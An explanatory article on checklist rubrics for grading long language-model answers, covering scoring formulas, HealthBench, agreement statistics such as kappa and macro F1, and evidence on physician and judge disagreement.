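# Checklist rubrics for grading open-ended model outputs: effects on judge agreement and on gaming

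## What is a checklist rubric, and how does it produce a score?

A checklist rubric is a list of explicit, usually weighted criteria for grading one answer. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines these verdicts with the weights to produce a score. Since about 2024, researchers have used rubrics to grade large language models on tasks where a good answer is several paragraphs long and two good answers may be very different.

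### Why one correct answer is not enough

A machine can easily mark a sum, which has one right result, or a program, which either passes its tests or fails them. For long answers, early researchers relied on ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) tested a version of ROUGE on questions such as what causes traffic, and found that it barely separated valid answers from invalid ones. Trivial baselines scored almost as well as strong human answers. Two good answers can have few phrases in common, since one might explain traffic by bottlenecks at junctions and another by how one driver's braking spreads backwards through a queue.

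*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that an answer's style and length, and the category of the question, biased automatic scores. The study used 5,236 answers from several language models, and people rated 2,079 of them. Finer-grained evaluation improved only some of the automatic measures.

The usual replacement is a judge (also called a verifier, grader or autorater), a language model that receives the question, the answer and grading instructions, and returns an assessment. In the simplest setup, the instructions ask for one number, such as a score from 1 to 10, and the judge needs no reference answer. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists known weaknesses of such judges, including a preference for longer answers and for text the judge itself produced. The main argument for rubrics in Dhole's *RubricRAG* (2026) is that a single number rarely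 shows what was wrong with an answer. For example, an answer could get a 6 because it is correct but rambling, or because it is clear but contains one dangerous error.

### Kinds of rubric

Much of the vocabulary comes from education research. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, take two distinctions from the education researcher Brookhart. The first is between holistic grading, which applies all the criteria at once and gives one overall score, and analytic grading, which scores each criterion separately. An analytic grader might give an essay a 5 for organization and a 3 for fluency, where a holistic grader would give it a single 4. The second is between general rubrics, which fit a whole family of tasks, and task-specific rubrics, which fit only one task.

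With language models, "task-specific" normally means specific to one prompt, the text that a user sends. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a typical general criterion, that the response contains correct information, which a grader could apply to any question. A prompt-specific criterion names the information that the response should contain. Dhole compared the two approaches on medical questions, giving judges no criteria, five broad headings, criteria shared by clusters of similar questions, or criteria that physicians had written for the individual question. The judges picked the better of two answers most reliably with the question-specific criteria. With coarser criteria, they often marked both answers as satisfactory, which produced ties. The bad answers came from a model that Dhole had told to satisfy the rubrics of other, randomly chosen questions, so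 many were probably off-topic, and the result is weaker evidence about how well judges separate answers of similar quality.

Criteria also differ in the verdicts they allow. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a rubric atomic when each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. Graded criteria also allow verdicts between yes and no. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, supports criteria with binary verdicts, ordered levels (ordinal), or unordered categories (nominal).

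*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives partial credit on several of its scales, where a met criterion counts 1, a partly met one 0.5, an omission 0 and an error −0.5. One response met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 2.5 out of 7, or 35.71 on a scale of 100. Under strictly binary grading, the same response would score between 14.29, if the judge counted all three partly met criteria as unmet, and 57.14, if the judge counted them all as met.

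Brookhart defines a rubric as a set of criteria with descriptions of performance levels for each, so a bare list of yes-or-no items is a borderline case. Machine-learning papers still call such lists rubrics. Typically, the list is written for one prompt, and the judge marks each item separately as met or not met.

### One grading, step by step

Take an invented case. The prompt comes from a user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. She hit her head this morning, now has a headache, and wants to know which painkiller to take. The model answers that she should go to an emergency department now, that vomiting, confusion or drowsiness would be warning signs on the way, and that she can take ibuprofen for the pain. (Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely, so that last part is bad advice.)

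A physician has written four criteria for this prompt and attached a weight to each according to its importance. A judge reads the prompt, the answer and one criterion at a time:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to seek urgent medical care | +5 | met | +5 |
| Explains that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding in the skull | +3 | not met | 0 |
| Names warning signs to watch for | +2 | met | +2 |
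| Recommends a painkiller that increases bleeding | −4 | met | −4 |

The total is 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points.

The first three rows are presence criteria, which give an answer credit for containing something. The fourth is an absence criterion. It describes a fault, so a mark of "met" counts against the answer. Some rubric writers reword such items so that a good answer meets them ("does not recommend a painkiller that increases bleeding") and give them a positive weight. This affects the score, even though the item still checks for the same fault.

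Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so that its impression of one criterion doesn't affect its verdict on the next. This increases the number of requests, so three judges and four criteria need twelve. The judge must briefly explain each verdict, and it may answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The person running the evaluation has to decide beforehand whether to skip such items, count them as zero or give part credit.

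### From points to a score

A score of three points is hard to interpret on its own, because another prompt's rubric might be worth 40. Two common formulas convert an answer's points to a scale from 0 to 1.

The net-points formula divides the total by the sum of the positive weights:

$$\frac{5 + 2 - 4}{5 + 3 + 2} = \frac{3}{10} = 0.30$$

A negative result is set to 0, which is called clipping. Rao and Callison-Burch use this formula, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes it as the standard choice. A rubric with only negative weights needs a special case because there are no positive weights to divide by, so *Autorubric* starts the score at 1 and lowers it with each fault.

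The avoided-fault formula treats a fault that the answer did not commit as something earned. It adds the weights of the presence criteria that the answer met to the weights of the faults it avoided, and divides by the sum of all the weights with their minus signs dropped. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define their score this way. The warfarin answer committed the only listed fault, so it earns nothing there:

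$$\frac{5 + 2 + 0}{5 + 3 + 2 + 4} = \frac{7}{14} = 0.50$$

The same answer with the same verdicts scores 0.30 under the net-points formula and 0.50 under the other. An empty page meets no presence criterion and contains no faults, so it scores 0 under the first formula and 4/14, or 0.29, under the second. The table gives more cases.

| Answer | Net points | Net-points score | Avoided-fault score |
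|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three presence criteria, no fault | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The warfarin answer above | 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Empty page | 0 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Names warning signs, recommends ibuprofen | −2 | 0.00 (clipped) | 0.14 |
| Recommends ibuprofen and nothing else | −4 | 0.00 (clipped) | 0.00 |

The two formulas are closer relatives than the numbers suggest. Write *P* for the sum of the positive weights and *N* for the sum of the negative ones without their signs. Before clipping,

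$$\text{avoided-fault score} = \frac{P \times \text{net-points score} + N}{P + N}$$

The avoided-fault score is a weighted average of the net-points score and 1. Without clipping, both formulas therefore rank answers in the same order for a single rubric. Clipping makes the bottom three rows tie under the net-points formula, so harmful advice scores the same as an empty answer. The avoided-fault formula gives those rows different scores, but its score for an empty answer depends on how many faults the rubric lists. That score is 0 when the rubric lists none and may be half marks when it lists many, which affects averages over prompts.

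The phrasing of the criteria can turn one formula into the other. Gunjal and colleagues write their pitfalls in positive form ("the response avoids misinformation") with a weight of 0.9, against 1.0 for an essential criterion, and divide by the sum of all weights. With no negative weights, the calculation looks like the net-points formula, but it is effectively the avoided-fault formula. The weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' data also happen to be all positive, so the two formulas give identical results there. Someone comparing scores across papers has to look at the criteria as well as the equation.

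Both formulas are weighted sums, which *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) calls the default way to combine verdicts. Any weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. An answer that only sends the warfarin user to hospital gets 5 points, and so does one that explains the bleeding risk and names the warning signs but never tells her to see anyone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* objects to the standard formula mainly because easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. Gunjal and colleagues also tried what they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole checklist at once and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The designer doesn't have to tune weights, but nobody can trace the rating back to particular verdicts.

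### From classrooms to HealthBench

In schools, a rubric is a guide for scoring students' own work, such as essays, talks and science projects. ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics* lists three parts: evaluative criteria, quality definitions and a scoring strategy. Rubrics for language models had no single inventor. According to Wolfe, the instructions given to judges gradually became more detailed until they were rubrics. Two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) illustrate this change.

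*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models follow instructions by breaking 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, half of them positive, each beginning with the customer's number, and then a two-sentence summary. It is broken into eight questions, which are marked strictly. If a single review runs to two sentences, the answer to "is each review just one sentence long?" is no. Another of the eight questions, whether there are exactly ten reviews from ten different customers, combines two requirements, which makes it a compound criterion. Compound criteria are hard to avoid entirely, even when, as here, two experts had to agree that each requirement was atomic and clear.

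The *InFoBench* score is the number of yes answers across the whole benchmark divided by the number of questions, with no weights or penalties. Instructions with more questions therefore count for more. The harder half of the set has 248 of the 500 instructions but 1,560 of the questions, or 69% of the total.

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). It consists of 5,000 simulated health conversations, and the model under test answers the user's last message in each. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points as penalties, and a language model judges the answers.

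Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across many, including one about referral to emergency care. Physicians also graded a large set of model responses against the consensus criteria, and did not always agree with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 AI-written summaries from Google's search results with HealthBench's rubrics, sending one request per criterion to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the original grading prompt. Of the 41,180 criteria, 85% were specific to one conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid. The median rubric had 12 criteria; the shortest had 2 and the longest 48.

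HealthBench scores each conversation with the net-points formula and then averages over conversations, so a long rubric counts no more than a short one, unlike in *InFoBench*. Published accounts differ on when scores are clipped. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each response's score to the range from 0 to 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which reports following the official protocol, allows negative conversation scores and clips only the final mean. If a model scores 0.8 on one conversation and −0.4 on another, the first method gives 0.40 and the second gives 0.20. Clipping each response therefore makes a model that occasionally gives dangerous advice look considerably better.

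The designers also sorted the material into seven themes and five axes so that users can see more than the average score. Dhole lists the axes as accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Users have some reason to look beyond the average, because it can hide thin coverage of a topic. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations and found that 26.8% concerned postpartum depression, 4.5% suicidal crisis and 0.9% psychosis. That is about 15 conversations on suicidal crisis and 3 on psychosis, too few to support much of a claim about either. The mental health scores were within 0.05 of the overall scores.

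### Two uses for the same number

The most familiar use of a rubric score is comparing models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports a study that tested five systems on 500 HealthBench items. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100, while two specialized clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, scored 62.6 and 61.3.

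The same score can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria per prompt to produce that reward. The prompt, criteria, judge and formula can all stay the same as in a benchmark. But a formula that gives an empty answer 0.29 will then do so during training too, where scores change the model.

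## How is agreement measured, and how much do human experts agree?

A rubric score depends on the grader as well as the answer. In the warfarin example, the judge decided that the answer did not explain the risk of bleeding in the skull. A more generous grader might have accepted the advice to go to hospital as explaining it, and that one verdict would have raised the net-points score from 0.30 to 0.60. Researchers measure how often graders disagree by having two of them mark the same answers against the same criteria and comparing the verdicts.

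### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which the graders coincide. (Papers that treat one grader as correct call it accuracy.) Its weakness is that it depends heavily on how often the criteria are met. Suppose judges A and B each give 100 verdicts and agree on 85 of them, on two different sets of answers:

| Answers | Both "met" | Both "not met" | Only A "met" | Only B "met" | Raw agreement |
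|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good | 80 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 85% |
| Mixed | 45 | 40 | 8 | 7 | 85% |

On the mostly good answers, A marks 88% of the criteria as met and B marks 87%. If they had assigned verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 78% of them (0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13), so their 85% agreement is only about 7 points better than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance from the two graders' rates:

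$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. For the two sets of answers it comes to

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.7812}{1 - 0.7812} \approx 0.31 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.85 - 0.5012}{1 - 0.5012} \approx 0.70$$

Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. The low kappa is less surprising given how often the judges disagreed about failures. On the mostly good answers, at least one judge marked 20 criteria as not met, but both judges did so for only 5 of them. That disagreement matters to anyone using the rubric to find faults.

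Real judges show the same pattern. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found high raw agreement between judges but near-zero or negative coefficients, particularly in one category of harm. The gap was smaller in *Autorubric*, where Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade long research reports against 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

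### Alpha, macro F1 and tau

Kappa in this form compares two graders, while Krippendorff's alpha works for any number. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle missing verdicts. On a 1-to-5 scale, it can also treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Han and Kim (2026) used it in *Agreement Without Alignment* for a panel of five judges, on both yes-or-no criteria and rating scales.

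Macro F1 is common in medical benchmarks, where the question is usually how well a judge reproduces physicians' verdicts. It starts with a separate F1 score for each kind of verdict. For "met", this is

$$F_1^{\text{met}} = \frac{2 \times \text{both met}}{2 \times \text{both met} + \text{all splits}}$$

and the formula for "not met" is the same with the shared "not met" verdicts in place of the shared "met" ones. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two. For the mostly good answers it is the average of 0.91 and 0.40, or 0.66. As *LiveMedBench* (2026) explains, averaging in this way prevents the commoner verdict from dominating the result. A judge that marks everything as met gets 0 for half of it.

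Kendall's tau measures how similarly two graders order the same answers or models, so it suits total scores better than single verdicts. It is the number of pairs the graders put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A version called tau-b adjusts for ties.

Two versions of a rubric can produce a high tau even when many individual verdicts differ. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to the Japanese health system, and compared the result with a plain machine translation. The two versions ranked 18 models similarly, with a tau of 0.817. If no models tied, 139 of the 153 pairs of models kept their order. But among criteria whose text differed between the versions, 17.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded again. The translated rubric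 could therefore be adequate for choosing a model, but it would fairly often mislead someone studying what a model gets wrong.

Here are all five measures on the two invented sets of 100 verdicts:

| Measure | Mostly good | Mixed | Usual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 | First look at any set of verdicts |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 | Two graders, yes-or-no or category verdicts |
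| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.70 | Panels, missing verdicts, rating scales |
| Macro F1 | 0.66 | 0.85 | A judge against human verdicts |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.31 | 0.70 | Rankings and total scores |

### What to report

Kappa, alpha and tau-b are nearly equal here, as expected for yes-or-no verdicts. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) prove that on such verdicts tau-b equals Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient, so reporting more than one of them adds no information. For a panel, alpha and Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to several graders, differ only by a negligible correction for sample size. These results don't apply to ratings from 1 to 5, where the coefficients measure different things.

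Kappa adds a little to phi because it falls below phi when the judge marks criteria as met more or less often than the human does. But the gap can be tiny. In one of their examples, the human marks 50% of criteria as met and the judge marks 60%, while kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408. Comparing the rates directly is easier.

Their checklist has eleven items. The most useful is probably the request for the full table of joint verdicts, because every coefficient discussed so far can be the same for a strict judge and a lenient one. Swapping the numbers of wrong fails and wrong passes doesn't change any of them. For example, a judge that wrongly fails 15 criteria and wrongly passes none gets the same kappa as one that wrongly passes 15 and wrongly fails none.

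Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, encountered the related problem of common verdicts while choosing a judge for a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Ren tested five judges against 6,853 criterion verdicts from HealthBench's physicians. The table below covers four of the judges and only the cases on which the physicians agreed. It shows three of Ren's columns, plus macro F1 and kappa calculated from them.

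| Judge | Raw agreement | Agrees when physicians say "met" | Agrees when physicians say "not met" | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.64 | 0.32 |

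A program that always answers "met" scores 13 points higher than GPT-5 on raw agreement. Macro F1 and kappa penalize this, but they still rank Llama-4 Maverick above gpt-oss-120b, even though Llama marks as met more than half of the criteria that physicians agreed were not met. No single coefficient in the table would have led to choosing gpt-oss-120b. Ren chose it for its balance between the two columns and because its overall rate of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians'.

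Several other items on the checklist cover decisions that papers often don't report. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on judges and found that the papers rarely stated how ties, invalid outputs and refusals to give a verdict were handled. These choices affect the result. In a worked example of 100 verdicts, the judge and the human each answer "cannot assess" 20 times. Kappa is 0.42 if one drops every case in which either gave that answer, 0.39 if one counts these answers as "not met", and 0.37 if one keeps them as a third category. Dropping the cases also leaves only 70, perhaps the easier ones.

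Researchers should also report whether they pooled all verdicts, averaged over criteria, or compared whole answers. The term "macro" is ambiguous because macro-averaging usually means averaging over criteria, but macro F1 in the HealthBench literature averages over the two kinds of verdict. If every grader gives the same verdict on a criterion, phi is undefined and kappa is uninformative, so the authors recommend reporting the counts and marking the coefficient as not available. Because misreading one answer can make several verdicts wrong, confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole answers rather than single verdicts.

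### How often physicians split

Measuring agreement with human experts assumes that their verdicts are worth matching. OpenAI released physicians' individual verdicts on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which allows an unusually large test of this assumption. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed this collection, known as the meta-evaluation, which contains 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer to one conversation, graded on one criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

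Agreement in 77.5% of cases sounds respectable. But two graders who said "met" 77% of the time without reading would split on only about 35% of cases, so the chance-corrected figure is roughly 0.36. (This calculation ignores the few cases with more than two graders.)

HealthBench (2025) reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as judge. The figure between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes, so the judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Han and Kim's panel of judges from 2026 scored 0.681 against the physicians' majority verdict on a sample of the same data. This lower score doesn't show that newer judges are worse, because Han and Kim left out ties and used the benchmark's annotation guideline as their rubric instead of the official grading prompt, which did worse in their tests.

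Medical judges are now usually measured against the agreement between physicians. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded the same answers, and each was compared with the other two, with a fourth called in where those two disagreed. The researchers accepted the judge if its macro F1 was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its confidence interval included their mean. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested judges on five clinical tasks and found that no single base model matched physician agreement on all five.

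Agreement between experts is not strictly a ceiling on how often a judge can agree with them, though Borgohain and Mariathas call it one. Suppose each physician departs from the best verdict in 12.9% of cases, independently of the others. Two physicians would then agree 77.5% of the time, as in HealthBench, while a judge that always gave the best verdict would agree with any one of them 87.1% of the time. A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other does as well as another physician, but could still improve.

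### What the splits depend on

Borgohain and Mariathas first modelled the verdicts using only which physician gave each one and which criterion it was for. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance and the physician 2.4%, so individual leniency mattered little. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. They also found seven physicians whose marking stood out, but removing their verdicts lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

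They then modelled whether the physicians disagreed. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the measure and the model. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, but physicians can still agree that an answer fails a hard criterion.

Most of the other possible explanations for disagreement did no better. Among 26 medical specialties, none of the 300 pairwise comparisons showed a reliable difference. HealthBench's labels for theme and category explained almost none of the remaining variation in verdicts. Criteria that called for a value judgement drew somewhat more split verdicts than factual ones, but a model with this feature and two measures of length had a pseudo-R² (a rough analogue of variance explained) of just 1.2%. Given one split and one unanimous case, a predictor based on features such as word count identified the split one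 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictors that used numerical representations of the full text did slightly worse than guessing.

Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some prompts as containing either uncertainty that more information could reduce, such as missing context or an ambiguous phrase, or only uncertainty that medical knowledge could not resolve.

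| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Split rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Some that more information could reduce | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Missing context more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed. If a parent asks about a child's fever without giving the child's age, for example, physicians have to decide whether a good answer asks for the age first or gives advice straight away. A separate label for insufficient context was also associated with higher odds of disagreement (odds ratio 1.56). Genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect, although the interval doesn't rule out a modest one. A plausible reason is that physicians can agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unsettled.

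The 2.55 comes from the raw split rates, so it isn't adjusted for the criteria involved. If prompts with missing context tended to have more contentious criteria, part of the effect is due to the criteria. The labels also explain little overall, with a pseudo-R² of 3.4%.

Physicians also disagreed most on borderline answers. They disagreed in 38.5% of cases where the average rate of "met" verdicts was below half, and in 1.9% where it was above 94%. The fitted disagreement curve rises and then falls as quality increases. Much of this pattern is arithmetic, because quality was calculated from the same verdicts that define a disagreement. The effect remained when each case was left out of its own quality calculation, with a pseudo-R² of 3.0%.

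### Is the disagreement structural?

Borgohain and Mariathas's data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the limit on agreement is "largely structural" and that better rubrics alone will not change it.

The 81.8% residual combines disagreement among physicians with differences between the answers they graded, because the model of verdicts has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. Even if every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference counts toward the residual. Two physicians differ on about 22% of cases, which corresponds to a within-case variance of 0.11, half that rate. The residual variance is 0.148. After allowing for the physicians' leniency, roughly 0.04 of it, or more than a quarter, comes from differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

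Yes-or-no data also make a large residual almost inevitable. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. If the whole profession were evenly divided on a case, two physicians picked at random would still agree half the time, so half of the most contentious cases would look unanimous. Given a split rate of 22.5%, splits would be most predictable if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of cases and all agreed on the other 55%. Even then, knowing which cases were which would explain only about 35% of the variance in splits. The criterion explains 3.9% in the simplest linear model, which is about a ninth of that maximum and still small.

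The paper notes part of this problem and also fits the model in logistic form, which gave the 6.9%. But a logistic model fixes the residual variance at π²/3 (about 3.29) by definition, so it cannot show that the noise is that large.

No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how many splits come from settled differences of opinion and how many from a physician who would have answered differently on another day. The second kind may be common. In a study the paper cites, pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. The rating format may create further splits. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that raters often have to choose one verdict when they would consider several reasonable. Two physicians who both think "met" and "not met" are defensible could therefore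 give different verdicts even though they agree about the case.

The larger gap is that nobody in this study rewrote a criterion and had physicians grade again. The 34 existing criteria differ little in how much physicians disagree on them, but this doesn't show how a better-written criterion would affect agreement, particularly if all 34 share a weakness, such as being too general. Hisada and colleagues had pairs of physicians grade answers on conversation-specific criteria. The pairs agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, slightly less often than HealthBench's physicians, but their kappa was higher, at 0.51 against roughly 0.36. The physicians, answers and country all differed, so specificity may not explain the higher kappa. Still, a limit on agreement estimated from 34 general criteria may not apply to the other 48,000.

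## Do graders agree more with a checklist than with an overall score?

Human graders usually agree more with each other when they use a checklist, and so do language-model judges. The size of the gain varies, and checklists don't always make judges agree more with people. In one study, a checklist for relevance greatly raised agreement between judges but didn't change their agreement with human ratings. Some of the larger published gains may also come partly from comparing agreement coefficients that measure different things.

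The usual argument for checklists is that yes-or-no questions avoid both the subjectivity of numerical ratings and judges' tendency to favour an answer because of its position in a pair. This argument appears in *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library that packages ten published methods of writing checklists.

### Students and surgeons

Teachers and medical examiners were comparing checklists with overall ratings long before language models existed. *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies from education and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic and topic-specific and come with sample answers or training for the graders. The review was less encouraging about validity, which is whether a score measures the intended ability, because a rubric doesn't make a judgement valid by itself. For example, teachers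 could agree almost perfectly on how many sources an essay cites and still learn little about whether its argument works.

The medical evidence is less favourable to checklists. *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment* (Ilgen and colleagues, 2015) reviews 45 studies in which examiners used both methods on simulated procedures, about half of them surgical. Examiners agreed about as much with either method, with a pooled reliability of 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. A trainee's global ratings were more consistent from one exercise to the next (0.80 against 0.69 for checklists). Evidence of validity based on relationships with other measures, such as a trainee's experience, was similar for the two methods. The reviewers thought that global ratings might better capture the subtler parts of expertise.

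The two reviews are compatible. A global rating scale in surgery often has several broad headings, such as instrument handling and the flow of the operation, and describes good and bad performance under each. Such a scale is already fairly structured, so a checklist adds less to it than to a single mark out of ten.

### The same experts, two methods

InFoBench offers the most direct comparison on language-model answers. Qin and colleagues asked three experts in language processing to grade five models' answers to 50 of the benchmark's instructions. The experts first rated each answer from 1 to 5, using a short description of each level, and then answered the checklist's yes-or-no questions about the same answers.

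To compare the two methods on equal terms, the researchers converted both sets of scores into preferences. For each instruction and each pair of models, an expert had either scored the first model higher, scored the second higher, or scored them equally. They then calculated Fleiss' kappa across the three experts:

| Instructions | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set (25) | 0.24 | 0.54 |
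| Hard set (25) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| All (50) | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The checklist nearly doubled agreement. The paper describes the advantage as especially clear on the hard set, but its table shows a larger gain on the easy set (0.30) than on the hard set (0.19). This is slightly surprising because the easy set has more of the vague criteria, such as whether a questionnaire is "helpful" to hotel guests.

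The order of the two tasks is a weakness. The experts always gave their ratings first, so that the checklist could not influence them, but this meant they had already read and thought about every answer when they reached the checklist questions. I'd guess that familiarity explains only a small part of such a large gain, but the design can't rule out a larger effect. Qin and colleagues also didn't test validity. They treated the experts' majority verdicts as correct, so they had no outside standard to judge whether the checklist scores were better as well as more consistent.

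*TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook et al., 2024) tested a milder intervention. Human graders still gave an overall score, but some could consult a checklist written by a language model. Agreement rose from a low 0.194 without the checklist to 0.256 with it. Consulting a checklist evidently raises agreement much less than having its answers determine the score, although the two studies used different graders and tasks.

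### Early claims for judges

In Cook and colleagues' TICK method, a language model reads the instruction and writes a few yes-or-no questions for it. A judge answers the questions, and the score is the share of yes answers. Judgments made this way exactly matched human preferences 52.2% of the time, compared with 46.4% when the judge gave a score directly.

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) built longer checklists for whole tasks instead of single prompts. People first divided a broad quality such as fluency into parts like grammar and formatting, and wrote three to five seed questions for it. GPT-4o then added variants and more detailed versions, and removed questions that overlapped or strayed from the quality's definition. The final checklists had 20 to 35 questions per quality. A judge's score was again the share of yes answers.

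The study tested twelve judges, from small open models to GPT-4 Turbo, mainly on news summaries (SummEval) and replies in conversations (Topical-Chat). Its main comparison was between the checklist and G-Eval, which asks the judge for a single rating of each quality. With the checklist, agreement between the twelve judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 on conversations. The gain on conversations was smaller when measured by Fleiss' kappa, from 0.34 to 0.45.

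The judges' agreement with humans improved less than their agreement with each other. Their average correlation with human ratings of the summaries rose from 0.40 to 0.48, and most of the gain came from judges that had correlated poorly when they gave ratings instead of using a checklist. Mistral-Small went from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.51 to 0.52. Results also differed widely between qualities, which the averages don't show. The table below combines the published alphas with averages and counts calculated from the paper's results for each judge on summaries.

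| Quality | Alpha between judges, ratings → checklist | Mean correlation with humans, ratings → checklist | Judges closer to humans with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.08 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.57 | 12 of 12 |
| Fluency | 0.16 → 0.44 | 0.23 → 0.39 | 11 of 12 |
| Factual consistency | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.51 | 5 of 12 |
| Relevance | 0.08 → 0.76 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 3 of 12 |

Relevance is the odd case. The checklist produced by far the largest gain in agreement between judges and no gain at all in agreement with people. Nine of the twelve judges tracked the human ratings slightly less well than before. (The result for factual consistency is mixed rather than negative, because on QAGS, a separate dataset about nothing else, nine of the twelve judges did better with the checklist.)

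### How much of the gain is real?

Checklists raise agreement between judges partly because they offer fewer options. Two judges who give an answer 4 and 5 on a five-point scale disagree, but they would agree if the only options were good and bad. Lee and colleagues tested this by collapsing G-Eval's ratings into two categories. Among the three largest open models, this raised kappa on summaries from 0.16 to 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the checklist. Having fewer options therefore accounts for more than half of the gap between G-Eval's original ratings and the checklist for these models, and about a third across all twelve judges.

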